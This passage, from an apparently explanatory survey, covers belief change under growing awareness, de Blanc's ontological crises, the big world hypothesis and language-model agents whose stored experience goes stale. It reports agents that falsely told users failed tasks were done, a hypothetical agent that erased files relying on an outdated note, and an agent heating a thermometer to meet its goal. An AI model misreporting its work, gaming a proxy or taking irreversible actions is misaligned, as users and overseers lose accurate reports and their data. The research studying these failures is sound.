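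Her own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't conscious of. Suppose the singer shouts that he and Bob are both tenants. A first-time guest at what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, but an old friend who had often stayed in the cosy flat would be astonished. Neither had ever thought of another tenant, so conscious thoughts about one can't explain the difference. If they had some degree of belief all along that there was another tenant, ordinary conditioning can explain much of how their beliefs change.

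Mahtani leaves open whether this works for radically new concepts. It also seems to fit people better than simple programs, because a weather program with only two possible values for tomorrow, neither of them hail, has no implicit probability for hail.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, interprets the same cases differently, by separating two stages. The agent first revises what it is aware of, then extends its beliefs to the new possibilities. A rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and needs a theory of the first. This would account for the difference between the two cases. The guest treats the other tenant as an alternative to Bob and the landlord, while the coin-watcher treats Stonehenge as a possibility within tails. Once the agent has decided how the new possibility relates to the old ones, keeping the old ratios gives the sensible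 answer in both cases. How an agent should make that decision remains unexplained.

The dispute is unresolved. The philosopher Richard Bradley endorsed the general form of the rule in a 2017 book, and his *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022) addresses challenges to the book on this and other points. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew says that his field does not yet have a satisfactory account of how they should.

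### Room for "something else"

A person could avoid starting from zero by reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". With 0.1 set aside, rain gets 0.54 and sun 0.36. When the person learns that hail is possible, they can move, say, 0.08 from the catch-all to hail and leave 0.02 for whatever is still unknown. The probabilities of rain and sun don't have to change, so their ratio stays the same.

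Steele and Stefánsson describe several versions that philosophers have proposed. One has a single catch-all for the denial of every theory so far, and another has a separate placeholder for each theory that nobody has formulated. In a third, the placeholders form a fixed hierarchy and new theories fill them in. A hierarchy could handle the coin, as long as it already had a place for "tails, but not a lion".

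An agent can assign a probability to a catch-all but can't derive predictions from it. Suppose the person hears a loud rattling on the roof, which happens on 10 per cent of rainy days and 1 per cent of sunny ones. To update by Bayes' rule, the person also needs the chance of rattling given "something else", but that description is too vague to determine it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the probability of the catch-all rises from 10 to 46 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the probability falls to 8 per cent.

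Deciding what to do is also difficult, because an unknown outcome has no known consequences. Karni and Vierø (2016) partly address this with a model of people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. These people have a degree of belief that they will meet an unknown consequence, and they assign that consequence a utility, although it may not exist. The model can capture whether they dread the unknown or look forward to it, but it gives them no reason to put the car in the garage, because "something else" isn't linked to dented cars.

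Such problems have led many philosophers to conclude that catch-alls are defective and that Bayesian theory needs amending. But de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all growth in awareness is refinement, meaning that a person becomes able to tell apart possibilities they had lumped together. This is close to Savage's definition of a small world, and it allows the orthodox theory to stay as it is. Even if this description is right, an agent that has just discovered hail still has to work out which of its old possibilities included hail and how much of their probability hail should get.

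The timing of a discovery matters more for an agent that commits in advance. *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses advanced AI systems that might bind themselves to a plan and then discover something that would have changed it. For instance, a system could commit to a bargaining strategy before it has thought of certain attitudes to fairness. A system that commits earlier has less time to think of what it is missing.

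### A goal written for another model

An agent that has decided what to believe about a new possibility may still not know whether it is good or bad. Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the old consequences and their utilities and adds new ones. But sometimes a better model doesn't use the old terms at all.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects that its model can refer to. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then moves to a quantum model. In quantum physics atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all. The agent could predict the future better than before and yet have no way to tell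 which of the predicted states it should aim for.

The designers could forbid any change of ontology, but that would limit the agent's abilities. They could also write a new goal for the new model, but they may not understand a model that the agent has learned for itself. De Blanc instead looks for a systematic way to translate the old goal into the new model.

He works with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) like the delivery robot's, but with a finite number of hidden states and no rewards. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and another matrix, A, holds the probabilities of the observations. The old model has T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. Both have the same actions and observations.

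The translation is a function φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state that it might correspond to. It runs from new to old because the utility function can only evaluate old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s)·U₀(o)

over all old states o.

To choose φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave and ignores what anybody calls their states. He adds a second function, ψ here, that translates from old to new. The agent should be able to take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back and get about what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should agree on what the agent will observe. The best translation minimises

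Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q approximates a true distribution p. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes, added up here over the columns of the matrices, and it is zero if the two are identical. (The two observation terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words. His printed formula has an extra factor in each, which the sizes of the matrices don't allow.)

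### Four cells become five

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

A simple search from random starting points found several different translations, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The last column below shows the result of applying his translation to a different goal, which is to stand in the second of the four old cells.

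| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This goal was easy to translate, though, because the agent sees the right end only when it is there, so a goal of seeing the right end would have led to the same behaviour without any translation.

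The second goal involves a real difference between the models. The new middle cell gets about half the utility of cell 2, because it resembles old cell 2 and old cell 3 equally. Whether the designers would be half as satisfied with it depends on why they wanted the agent in cell 2, which can't be determined from the layout of the corridors.

Translating a state to the other model and back should also return roughly the same state, and de Blanc observes that it nearly does. This holds for the old model, where each of the two inner cells returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85. It holds less well for the new model, where the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and otherwise almost always lands in a neighbouring cell. Some loss is unavoidable because the new model has five cells and the old one has only four.

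In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early online discussion of the paper, one commenter agreed that the problem was important but thought it raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was at best highly premature. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different result if its two distributions are swapped. This asymmetry matters less than it might seem, because the formula measures the fit in both directions, and its total stays the same if the old and new models swap roles. But an agent that moves from four cells to five and then to six may not end up with the same goal as one that goes straight from four to six.

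de Blanc presents the method as a way to open the subject. He describes it as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, steps of different lengths or an agent that gets new sensors or motors. That last gap matters for machines like Ingenuity, whose engineers had to replace a sensor's data in the middle of its mission.

In practice, he expects the agent to consider many ontologies at once. The programmers would describe a family of them, and the method would translate the goal into each one before anyone switched the agent on. This avoids a crisis only if the true model belongs to the family, so the argument about closed worlds applies too.

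### Goals about percepts and goals in old terms

A designer can avoid translation by defining the goal over percepts, meaning everything the agent observes. The agent's possible sequences of observations stay the same whatever it comes to believe about atoms. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximise the numbers it receives through its reward channel.

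de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and a reward signal only stands in for them. Someone who wants a warm room could reward an agent for a thermometer reading of 20 °C. The agent could then satisfy its goal by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold. Percepts are also less permanent than they look, since a drifting sensor changes what a reading of 20 °C means, and a replacement sensor may produce readings of a different kind.

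Another proposal is to let the agent build any model but make it evaluate outcomes only in its original terms. The quantum agent would use its new physics to predict outcomes, then judge them by how atoms move. This approach has an advantage because a better model seldom makes the old one useless. Engineers still design bridges with classical physics, and temperature is still a useful summary of the air in a room.

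Keeping the old ontology for evaluation would protect the utility function from change, but the agent would still have to convert each prediction into the old terms, and that conversion is the function φ again. In the corridor, an agent standing in the middle cell of the five would have to say which of the four old cells it is in.

In a more cautious version, the agent moves its goal into the new model only after it finds a translation under which both models give the same answers to questions of value. Until then, it keeps the old terms. This guards against a hasty translation, but the agent can compare answers only in cases that the old model can describe. Two translations could give the same results in all of those cases but different results for something that exists only in the new model.

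The agent could also store labelled examples, such as records of rooms that people had called comfortable or uncomfortable, and learn the goal again from them in each new model. The examples don't depend on the old physics, so the agent doesn't need to translate between the models. But it can't use them to settle cases unlike any that people have labelled.

People seem to handle such changes without much trouble in everyday matters. Someone who learns that heat is the motion of molecules still wants a warm house. de Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values, since this could help in building agents meant to serve them.

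## Agents much smaller than their world

An agent may be able to represent every kind of thing in its world and still have too little memory to store them all. A delivery robot that can't hold its whole campus in memory, for example, keeps encountering change even though the laws of its world stay the same. A robot with more memory could add the missing variables, such as one for the market on the bridge, but this robot has no room for them.

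### A walk through black and white cells

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, illustrated this with a world that never changes. Twenty cells form a ring, ten consecutive black cells followed by ten white ones. At each step, the agent either moves to a neighbouring cell, left or right with equal probability, or looks at the colour of its current cell. It can't tell which cell it is in. It must predict the probability y that the next look will show black.

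The agent has one adjustable number, a weight w, and predicts

y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

After each look it updates the weight by

w ← w + α(s − y),

where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size. Its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the colour it saw.

Over a long walk, half of the looks show black, so the best fixed weight is 0, which always predicts 0.5 and gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per look. With a large α, the weight never settles. If the agent starts at 0 with α = 4, one black cell raises its predicted probability of black to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.92. The first white cell then gives a loss of 2.56, and the large update lowers the prediction to 0.23.

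Koop's master's thesis, *Investigating Experience* (2008), gives losses for this task, which she calls the Half-Moon World. The middle columns below show her results with the best α she tried for each row. The last column is a calculation for a different agent, which never learns but stores the last colour it saw and predicts that colour again with a fixed probability (98, 94 or 87 per cent).

| Steps spent looking | Best fixed weight | Continual updating | Fixed rule plus last colour |
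|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Continual updating does better because neighbouring cells usually have the same colour. Koop calls this property of experience temporal coherence. The advantage shrinks when the agent seldom looks, since it may have wandered into the other region between looks. When looks were rarest, Koop improved the result by letting the weight decay towards 0 between them, so that old evidence counted for less.

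However, the fixed rule does at least as well. The example shows that a small agent needs an internal state that changes with its surroundings, but this state doesn't have to be a learned weight. In Koop's agent, the weight is in effect a memory of recent colours, and the rule for updating it never changes. Whether the agent is learning or just remembering depends on whether we call that weight a parameter.

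Sutton and his co-authors made the same point with Go on a 5 × 5 board. Their program evaluated positions by small patterns of stones, so it couldn't give each position its own value. One version learned a single set of weights for all games. The other learned anew in each game by simulating how play might continue from the current position. Koop reports that this second version won most of the games with less learning time overall. The rules of Go stay the same, but a pattern's value depends on the rest of the board.

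### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that in many decision problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it has to rely on approximations. The most useful approximation depends on where the agent currently is, so the agent should keep adjusting instead of using one compromise everywhere.

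Javed and Sutton expect approximation to remain necessary however powerful computers become. One reason to agree is that an agent's world contains other computers, so it becomes more complex as computers improve. For example, a trading program that doubles its memory will soon face rivals that have done the same.

The last step of the argument depends on recent experience being a good guide to what comes next, as well as on the world's size. If the agent in the ring jumped to a random cell before every look, the last colour it saw would not help it predict the next one, and always predicting 0.5 would be best even on a ring of a billion cells.

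### A limit on information

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, put the idea into mathematical terms. Let Hₜ be everything the agent has observed up to time t, and Uₜ what it has in memory. Its capacity c limits the mutual information I(Hₜ; Uₜ), which is how much the memory reveals about the history. The world is non-stationary with respect to this agent if

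I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ₊₂, Xₜ₊₃, … | Uₜ)

never dies away to zero, where Xₜ₊₁ is the next observation. In other words, new observations go on containing information about the future that the agent's memory lacks.

Suppose a campus has 1,000 gates, each permanently open or shut, as decided long ago by a separate coin toss. A delivery robot that can store 1,000 bits about gates will eventually learn them all, and can then predict every gate it meets. A robot that can store only 100 bits can never remember them all, so from its point of view the same campus will always be non-stationary.

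Whether the smaller robot should keep learning depends on the order in which it meets the gates. If it comes to a random gate each time, any 100 gates are as good to remember as any others, so it can memorise the first 100, guess at the rest and be right 55 per cent of the time. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy can stop changing in such cases. But if the robot spends each week in one of ten districts, passing each of the district's 100 gates ten times, it should overwrite its memory every week. It then has to guess only the first time it passes each gate that week, and is right 95 per cent of the time. A robot that kept the first district in memory would still average 55 per cent.

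Kumar and colleagues also split an agent's prediction error into two parts. Forgetting is the loss of useful information from memory, and implasticity is the failure to take in useful information from a new observation. Information counts as useful only if it helps predict the future. A robot that will never return to a district therefore loses nothing by erasing what it knows about it, whereas many continual learning benchmarks penalise an agent for forgetting anything.

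They want researchers to test agents in simulated worlds that meet two requirements. The best agent of any finite capacity must never stop learning, and extra capacity must always bring a substantial gain. They express the second requirement as the lowest achievable error falling as 1/cᵏ, where c is capacity and k is some number above 0. If k is 1, ten times the capacity always cuts the error to a tenth. The campus doesn't meet the second requirement, because the error reaches zero at 1,000 bits and more capacity can't reduce it further.

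Common benchmarks don't fit the idea well either. In Permuted MNIST, experimenters scramble the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way for each task, and a network has to recognise the digits. Even an agent with unlimited memory couldn't foresee the next scrambling, so the need to learn doesn't come from the agent being small.

Kumar and colleagues propose Rule 110 as an alternative. It is a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A long enough row can carry out any computation. The agent sees part of the row and predicts what it will see next. In their test, deeper neural networks made smaller errors, roughly following a power law. However, their simulation joined the two ends of the row, so it had a finite number of states and a large enough agent could have mastered it.

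### Possibilities against memory states

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) borrows Savage's terms but defines them by how the number of possible states of the world compares with the agent's memory. One of N possible states is true, and it never changes. In each period the agent guesses the true state and then receives a noisy signal, but it never learns whether the guess was right. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would eventually become certain of the truth. Leung's agent has only M memory states, with fixed rules for what to guess in each and how to move between them.

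Leung lets the number of possibilities, N, grow in proportion to Mʰ, where M is the size of the agent's memory. When h is below 1, memory grows faster than the number of possibilities, and the error of the best design tends to zero, given some assumptions about the signals and the prior probabilities. When h is 1 or more, the agent hardly ever makes most of the possible guesses, whatever its design. In that case, if the prior probability is spread fairly evenly, the agent's chance of being right tends to zero even though its memory keeps growing. If one state has a prior probability of ½ and the others share the rest evenly, the agent can still get that one right, and its error tends to ½.

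Memory that grows only in proportion to the number of possibilities is therefore not enough. An agent with ten memory states per possibility, for example, does worse and worse as both numbers grow.

An agent with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ memory states, and a world of n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible states, so h = n/b. On this reading, the threshold is where the world has as many facts as the agent has bits, and any agent much smaller than its world is above it. The result sounds worse than it is, because in this part of the analysis a guess scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. An agent that got 990 of 1,000 facts right would score the same as one that got them all wrong.

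Leung's main finding is that an agent with too little memory may do best to ignore some possibilities. Suppose one of three routes is always the fastest, and each day's signal points to it with probability 0.5 and to each of the others with probability 0.25. An agent with three memory states could follow the latest signal and be right half the time. It could also ignore the third route and use the spare memory state as a halfway stage between the first two, so that it switches between them less easily. It is then right almost 80 per cent of the time if the first or second route is the fastest and never if the third is, or about 53 per cent of the time overall. By Leung's formulas, ignoring a route beats following the latest signal whenever the signal is less than three times as likely to point to the right route as to a given wrong one.

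Both agents keep changing their guesses forever, although the truth stays the same. The second must keep a small chance of changing its guess, or it could get stuck on the wrong route. Two agents with different amounts of memory can also disagree permanently after seeing the same signals. These results only partly support the big world hypothesis, because Leung's agent never revises the rules it fixed in advance. It copes with its limits by neglecting part of the world.

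### An agent made of cells

Both models impose the limit from outside, so a designer could remove it by raising c or M. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that such limits can be ad hoc, and that a limit on information is hard to measure except in simple cases. They instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

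Lewandowski and colleagues illustrate this with John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Their argument needs two properties of the game. It is universal, so suitable patterns of cells can carry out any computation, and it is local, so the same short-range law applies everywhere. Predicting a block of cells one step ahead requires knowing only the block and a border one cell wide, while predicting two steps ahead requires a border two cells wide.

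An agent in such a world is a finite block of cells. Some cells receive input, some produce output, and the rest hold the agent's internal state. The grid's law carries out the agent's computation, including any learning. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if outside events can reach the internal cells only through the input cells, then the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many hidden states. The grid's law never changes, and anything that surprises the agent comes from cells it can't see.

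Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the number of internal cells limits which sequences of inputs and outputs an agent can produce. For example, a block with n internal cells has at most 2ⁿ internal states. If its input stays constant, it must start to repeat itself within 2ⁿ steps, so it can't write out the digits of π forever. A larger block can go on for longer, but it is still finite, unlike the grid. They use the Game of Life to show that worlds with both properties exist, and don't suggest programming agents in it.

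The proof covers every such agent, but it doesn't show that any of them needs to keep learning. An agent on an otherwise empty grid is just as limited and has nothing to learn. The need to learn has to come from the agent's goal, and Lewandowski and colleagues propose such a goal.

### Interactivity

The goal uses algorithmic complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the sequence x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given y. An agent's interactivity is

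K(future) − K(future | past),

where "future" is its inputs and outputs over some coming period and "past" is those up to now.

In a simple example, the past and the future are each 1,000 symbols long, and each symbol is 0 or 1. If the future is all zeros, a short program can output it with or without the past, so interactivity is close to 0. If the future is 1,000 fresh coin tosses, the program needs about 1,000 bits either way, so interactivity is again close to 0. But if the past was 1,000 coin tosses and the future repeats them exactly, the program needs about 1,000 bits without the past and only a short copying instruction with it, so interactivity is about 1,000 bits. An agent can behave this way only if it has the capacity to store the 1,000 tosses. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that capacity sets both an upper and a lower bound on the highest interactivity an agent can reach in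 the long run.

Because no program can compute K in general, they measure prediction error instead. The agent's predictor learns to forecast its future observations and actions. They compare a frozen copy of this predictor with one that keeps learning, and define interactivity as the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. Suppose the agent's behaviour is a single number that rises by 1 at every step, and each copy predicts the last value it has learned. Over four steps the frozen copy is wrong by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so its squared errors add up to 30. The learning copy is wrong by 1 each time, so its squared errors add up to 4, and interactivity is 26. If the number never changed, interactivity would be 0.

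An agent that maximises this score looks for behaviour that it can predict only by continuing to learn. It has to keep changing what it does, because the predictor would eventually learn any fixed routine.

### Deep linear networks did better

Lewandowski and colleagues tested learning algorithms on this goal without an outside world. The agent observed only its own actions, each a list of numbers that its policy network calculated from the previous action. The predictor was linear. For the policy, they compared a standard deep network, whose units output zero for negative input, with a deep linear network. A linear network has no such cut-off, so it can compute only a linear function, however many layers it has.

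The usual network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern. The linear network sustained its interactivity, and its actions followed a wave that kept changing. A fixed linear predictor could track this wave for a short time, but only a predictor that kept learning could track it for longer. Widening the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, while deepening it raised interactivity a lot but also made it fluctuate more.

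Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse with loss of plasticity, the problem that the simulated ant ran into. Earlier studies found that linear networks avoid this problem. The explanation seems plausible, because a large enough network of the usual type can represent any linear function. It could in principle have produced the same wave, which suggests that the problem was in how it trained. Using a linear predictor in both cases may also have favoured the linear policy.

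They speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour with the same or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns the most reward. This is doubtful because their best performer, a linear network, can't learn to act only when exactly one of two warning lights is on, however much interactivity it sustains.

### Is the world always too big?

Kumar and colleagues take the fall in error as models grow as a sign of a big world, though it could also mean that agents are starting to fit their worlds inside them. In language models, error has fallen as a power of the computing used, so each tenfold increase has cut error by about the same proportion. In many classical statistical problems, by contrast, error falls exponentially and extra capacity soon stops mattering. But a power law can be steep or shallow. If error is proportional to capacity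 to the power of −0.1, ten times the capacity removes 21 per cent of the error, and if the power is −1, it removes 90 per cent. The trend also covers only the sizes that researchers have tried, so it can't rule out that some larger model would leave almost nothing to learn.

Some tasks are small enough for an agent to represent fully. An agent that could see which of the twenty cells it was in would need to store only one colour per cell. Koop says that no existing computer could represent every position in Go exactly. This is certainly true of the full 19 × 19 board, which has about 10¹⁷² arrangements of stones. But the 5 × 5 board has at most 3²⁵ arrangements, or about 850 billion. At one byte each, a table of their values would fit on an ordinary disk, and a program with the right table would not need to learn during the game. The tracking program won because its opponent was also a small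 agent. These examples don't refute Javed and Sutton, who made their claim about many problems and not all, but they show that one has to compare the agent with the particular task.

The formal results are also somewhat circular. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximising interactivity does worse than it could if it stops learning. But when a predictor stops learning, its frozen and learning copies are identical, so its interactivity score is zero by definition in any world. The theorem therefore can't show that a robot with parcels to deliver should keep learning. Kumar and colleagues likewise require that the best agent in their test worlds never stops learning. They say that worlds without this property "do not reflect reality", which may well be true, but they offer no measurements of real data to support it.

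Lewandowski and colleagues present the link between interactivity and adaptability as a thesis because they consider it speculative and philosophical. They defend the task as a test in which the agent's own learning creates the changes, so nobody has to design them by hand and better learners face harder problems. They also suggest adding interactivity to an ordinary reward to encourage exploration, which would show whether interactivity helps with goals that don't presuppose learning. They have not yet tried this, and they note that the agent would have to learn a model of its environment or estimate interactivity in some other way.

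### No complete model from the inside

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the usual theory of rational choice treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and may be able to hold all of it in their head. A real agent is more like a character in the game, because its model of the world has to fit inside its head, which is part of that world.

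Suppose a finite grid has 1,000 two-valued cells and the agent takes up 100 of them. The agent can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states and the rest of the grid in 2⁹⁰⁰, so the agent has a separate internal state for at most one in 2⁸⁰⁰ of its possible surroundings. It therefore can't have a model that distinguishes every state the world might be in. It may still know the grid's laws perfectly, since laws like those of the Game of Life fit in a sentence, and it can describe a large area briefly if the pattern there is regular.

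A complete model would also have to include the agent and the model itself. A system can contain a description of itself, as programs that print their own code do. But if the agent runs that description to predict its own actions, it enters the same endless regress as two players who simulate each other.

Lewandowski and colleagues formalise the difference in size between agent and world, but they clearly separate the agent's input from its internal state. In their framework, a stray pattern that hit the agent and wrecked it would count as one more input. Demski and Garrabrant regard the lack of any such separation as part of the problem, because the world can alter the parts an agent thinks with.

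For a Bayesian agent inside its world, the true world is too large to be one of its hypotheses, so its prior has no grain of truth. Its beliefs may then never settle. Suppose an agent observes tosses of a fair coin but has room for only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time or that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each toss multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of one hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives the agent odds of around 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favour of a false hypothesis. If the tossing goes on long enough, the less frequent outcome will become the more frequent one, and the agent will become just as sure of the other hypothesis. These reversals will keep happening even though the coin never changes.

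## Language-model agents with fixed weights in changing software

A large language model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. These normally stay fixed once a company puts the model into use. An agent built on such a model works by calling software tools, for example to edit files or book appointments. The simulated ant could relearn its gait by updating its weights, but this agent has to fit whatever it learns about its surroundings into its context, the text the model receives before each action.

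### Adapting through the context

The context can contain instructions, definitions of the available tools, the history of the task, the results of earlier tool calls and notes from earlier sessions. Run and Ding write the policy of such an agent as

π_θ(a | o, C)

where θ stands for the weights, a for the action, o for the current observation and C for the context. Because θ is fixed, the agent's response to the same observation can change only if C changes. If a calendar rejects a date written as 3/4/2026, the error message becomes part of C, and the model will probably write "3 April 2026" on its next attempt. To test for this kind of adaptation, one can give a model the same observation with two different contexts and check whether its actions change in the way that each context calls for.

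A context has a maximum length, so an agent needs a rule for choosing what goes into it. A common rule is to pick the stored notes that most resemble the current request. After the software changes, some notes are out of date, but they may resemble the request as closely as the accurate ones do. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) makes this point about stored procedures, which can fit the type of task but depend on an assumption that is no longer true.

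Run and Ding therefore judge a piece of context by its effect on present decisions. The value of an item c is

E[Q | C] − E[Q | C without c]

where Q is the reward that the agent can expect from its next action onwards. By this measure, an old note can be useful and a recent one harmful. A note's value can also turn negative while its wording stays the same.

### A note that "delete" is safe

A hypothetical agent tidies a company's shared files. In version 1 of its file tool, "delete" moves a file to a bin, where anyone can restore it. The agent records in its notes that deleting is safe. In version 2, "delete" erases the file permanently, and a new option called "archive" does what "delete" used to do. Both versions return "OK" for every request, so the agent cannot detect the change from the response.

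The note saves the agent from asking permission each time under version 1, but under version 2 it leads the agent to destroy files it would otherwise have asked about.

A longer history makes this worse if the agent gives every attempt equal weight. If the agent restored 40 deleted files before the update and its first attempt afterwards failed, it would estimate a 98 per cent chance of restoring the next one. With 400 earlier successes, the estimate would be 99.8 per cent.

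An agent that allows for change would instead consider whether an update had caused the failure. If restorations failed 1 per cent of the time under the old version and always fail under the new one, and there was a 2 per cent chance of such an update since the last success, then after a failed restoration Bayes' rule gives the probability of an update as 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 67 per cent. The number of earlier successes doesn't affect this result. By then the agent has lost a file. It could have detected the update without losing one by deleting an empty test file and looking in the bin, much as the gas detector's operator can add a known amount of gas and watch the reading.

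Run and Ding classify changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is. In this example, the meaning of an action changes abruptly. If the company goes back to version 1, the note will be right again, so the agent would do better to label it with the version than to erase it. The change is visible if the tool's definition describes the new behaviour, less visible if only the manual does, and invisible until too late if the agent has to learn of it from a failed restoration. An agent that passes a test in which the definition describes the change has shown that it can read instructions, but not that it could detect a hidden change.

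An average score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are clustered after a change. Two agents could each complete 80 of 100 tasks, one failing now and then and the other failing 20 times in a row after an update. Run and Ding want researchers to also report recovery time, which is how long an agent takes after a change to reach a chosen fraction of the best possible performance. They also propose measuring how much outdated context lowers an agent's performance. They recommend pairing a test in which the agent should drop its old notes with one in which it should bring them back, since an agent that uses only recent notes could pass the first and an agent that keeps everything could pass the second. Their survey is a preprint that mostly organises other people's work, so it can't show how badly real agents do on these measures.

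### Experienced agents and novices

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the "delete" example. The researchers built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, the agent had to list participants under "attendees" in one version of the calendar and under "guests" in the other. In the task list, the highest priority was 1 in one version and 4 in the other.

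An agent first completed a task on one version, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one. A third group of agents had no earlier task. The services accepted outdated requests with the same reply as correct ones and ignored any field they didn't know, so an event could end up in the calendar without its participants. Xu and colleagues tested six models. These are the shares of final tasks that the agents completed correctly:

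| What the documentation explains | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent needs | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Only the range of a number, not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The agents with outdated experience failed mainly because they didn't check whether it still applied. Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first attempt in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70 per cent of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience, whether valid or not, searched in at most 6 per cent of runs. They often repeated the old field name even when the tool definition in their context listed the new one. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll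 do the same." In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

More outdated experience also did more harm. Agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time with one outdated task earlier in the conversation, 33 per cent with three and 26 per cent with ten. Outdated notes, retrieved memories and saved scripts lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid ones, while a full outdated conversation lowered it by 53 points. In all of these formats, the agents almost always remembered the right content, such as the participants, but used the old interface to enter it.

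Experience can still help an agent. When the documentation is incomplete, experience raises the success rate from 63 to 100 per cent if the tool hasn't changed and lowers it to 23 per cent if it has. If an agent must either trust its experience or discard it, it should trust it when the chance of a change is below about 48 per cent. That threshold assumes all failures are equally bad, so it would be much lower for a tool that can erase files.

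### Notices, version labels and checks

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes version tracking for stored tool use as essential but rarely implemented. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a version label alone did little. Outdated notes lowered performance by 27 points without a version recorded in the memory file, and still lowered it by 20 points with one. Putting version numbers in the tool descriptions and adding a notice that the service had been updated raised success from 46 to 50 per cent.

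The effect of telling the agents to read the documentation before making changes depended on where the instruction appeared. Putting it in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) lowered success to 29 per cent, because the agents followed it in the earlier task but hardly ever in the final one. When it appeared next to the final request, every agent searched the documentation and success rose to 99 per cent. But success stayed at 25 per cent if the documentation didn't explain what the number meant.

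Telling agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch raised success to 69 per cent with incomplete documentation and 91 per cent with complete documentation. It required more than twice as many model calls as the same tasks did with valid experience. Reading back would also have come too late to recover a permanently deleted file.

The services were small and artificial, and the agents ran in a simple loop without the planning or checking steps that commercial products may add. The experimenters also designed the services to accept outdated requests without reporting an error. This behavior is plausible, since Xu and colleagues cite tests in which four of five production interfaces ignored an undeclared field, but a service that rejected unknown fields would give the agent a visible error.

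Earlier studies may have missed the problem because researchers wrote the agents' histories themselves. When Xu and colleagues wrote a history that included a step to check the result, the agents copied that step and succeeded 88 per cent of the time with outdated experience, instead of 46 per cent. Memories about people can also go out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which new evidence conflicts with something an agent has stored about a user. The models often accepted a question's outdated premise and had trouble recognising when one change in a user's life made related memories invalid.

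### Assumptions that come from training

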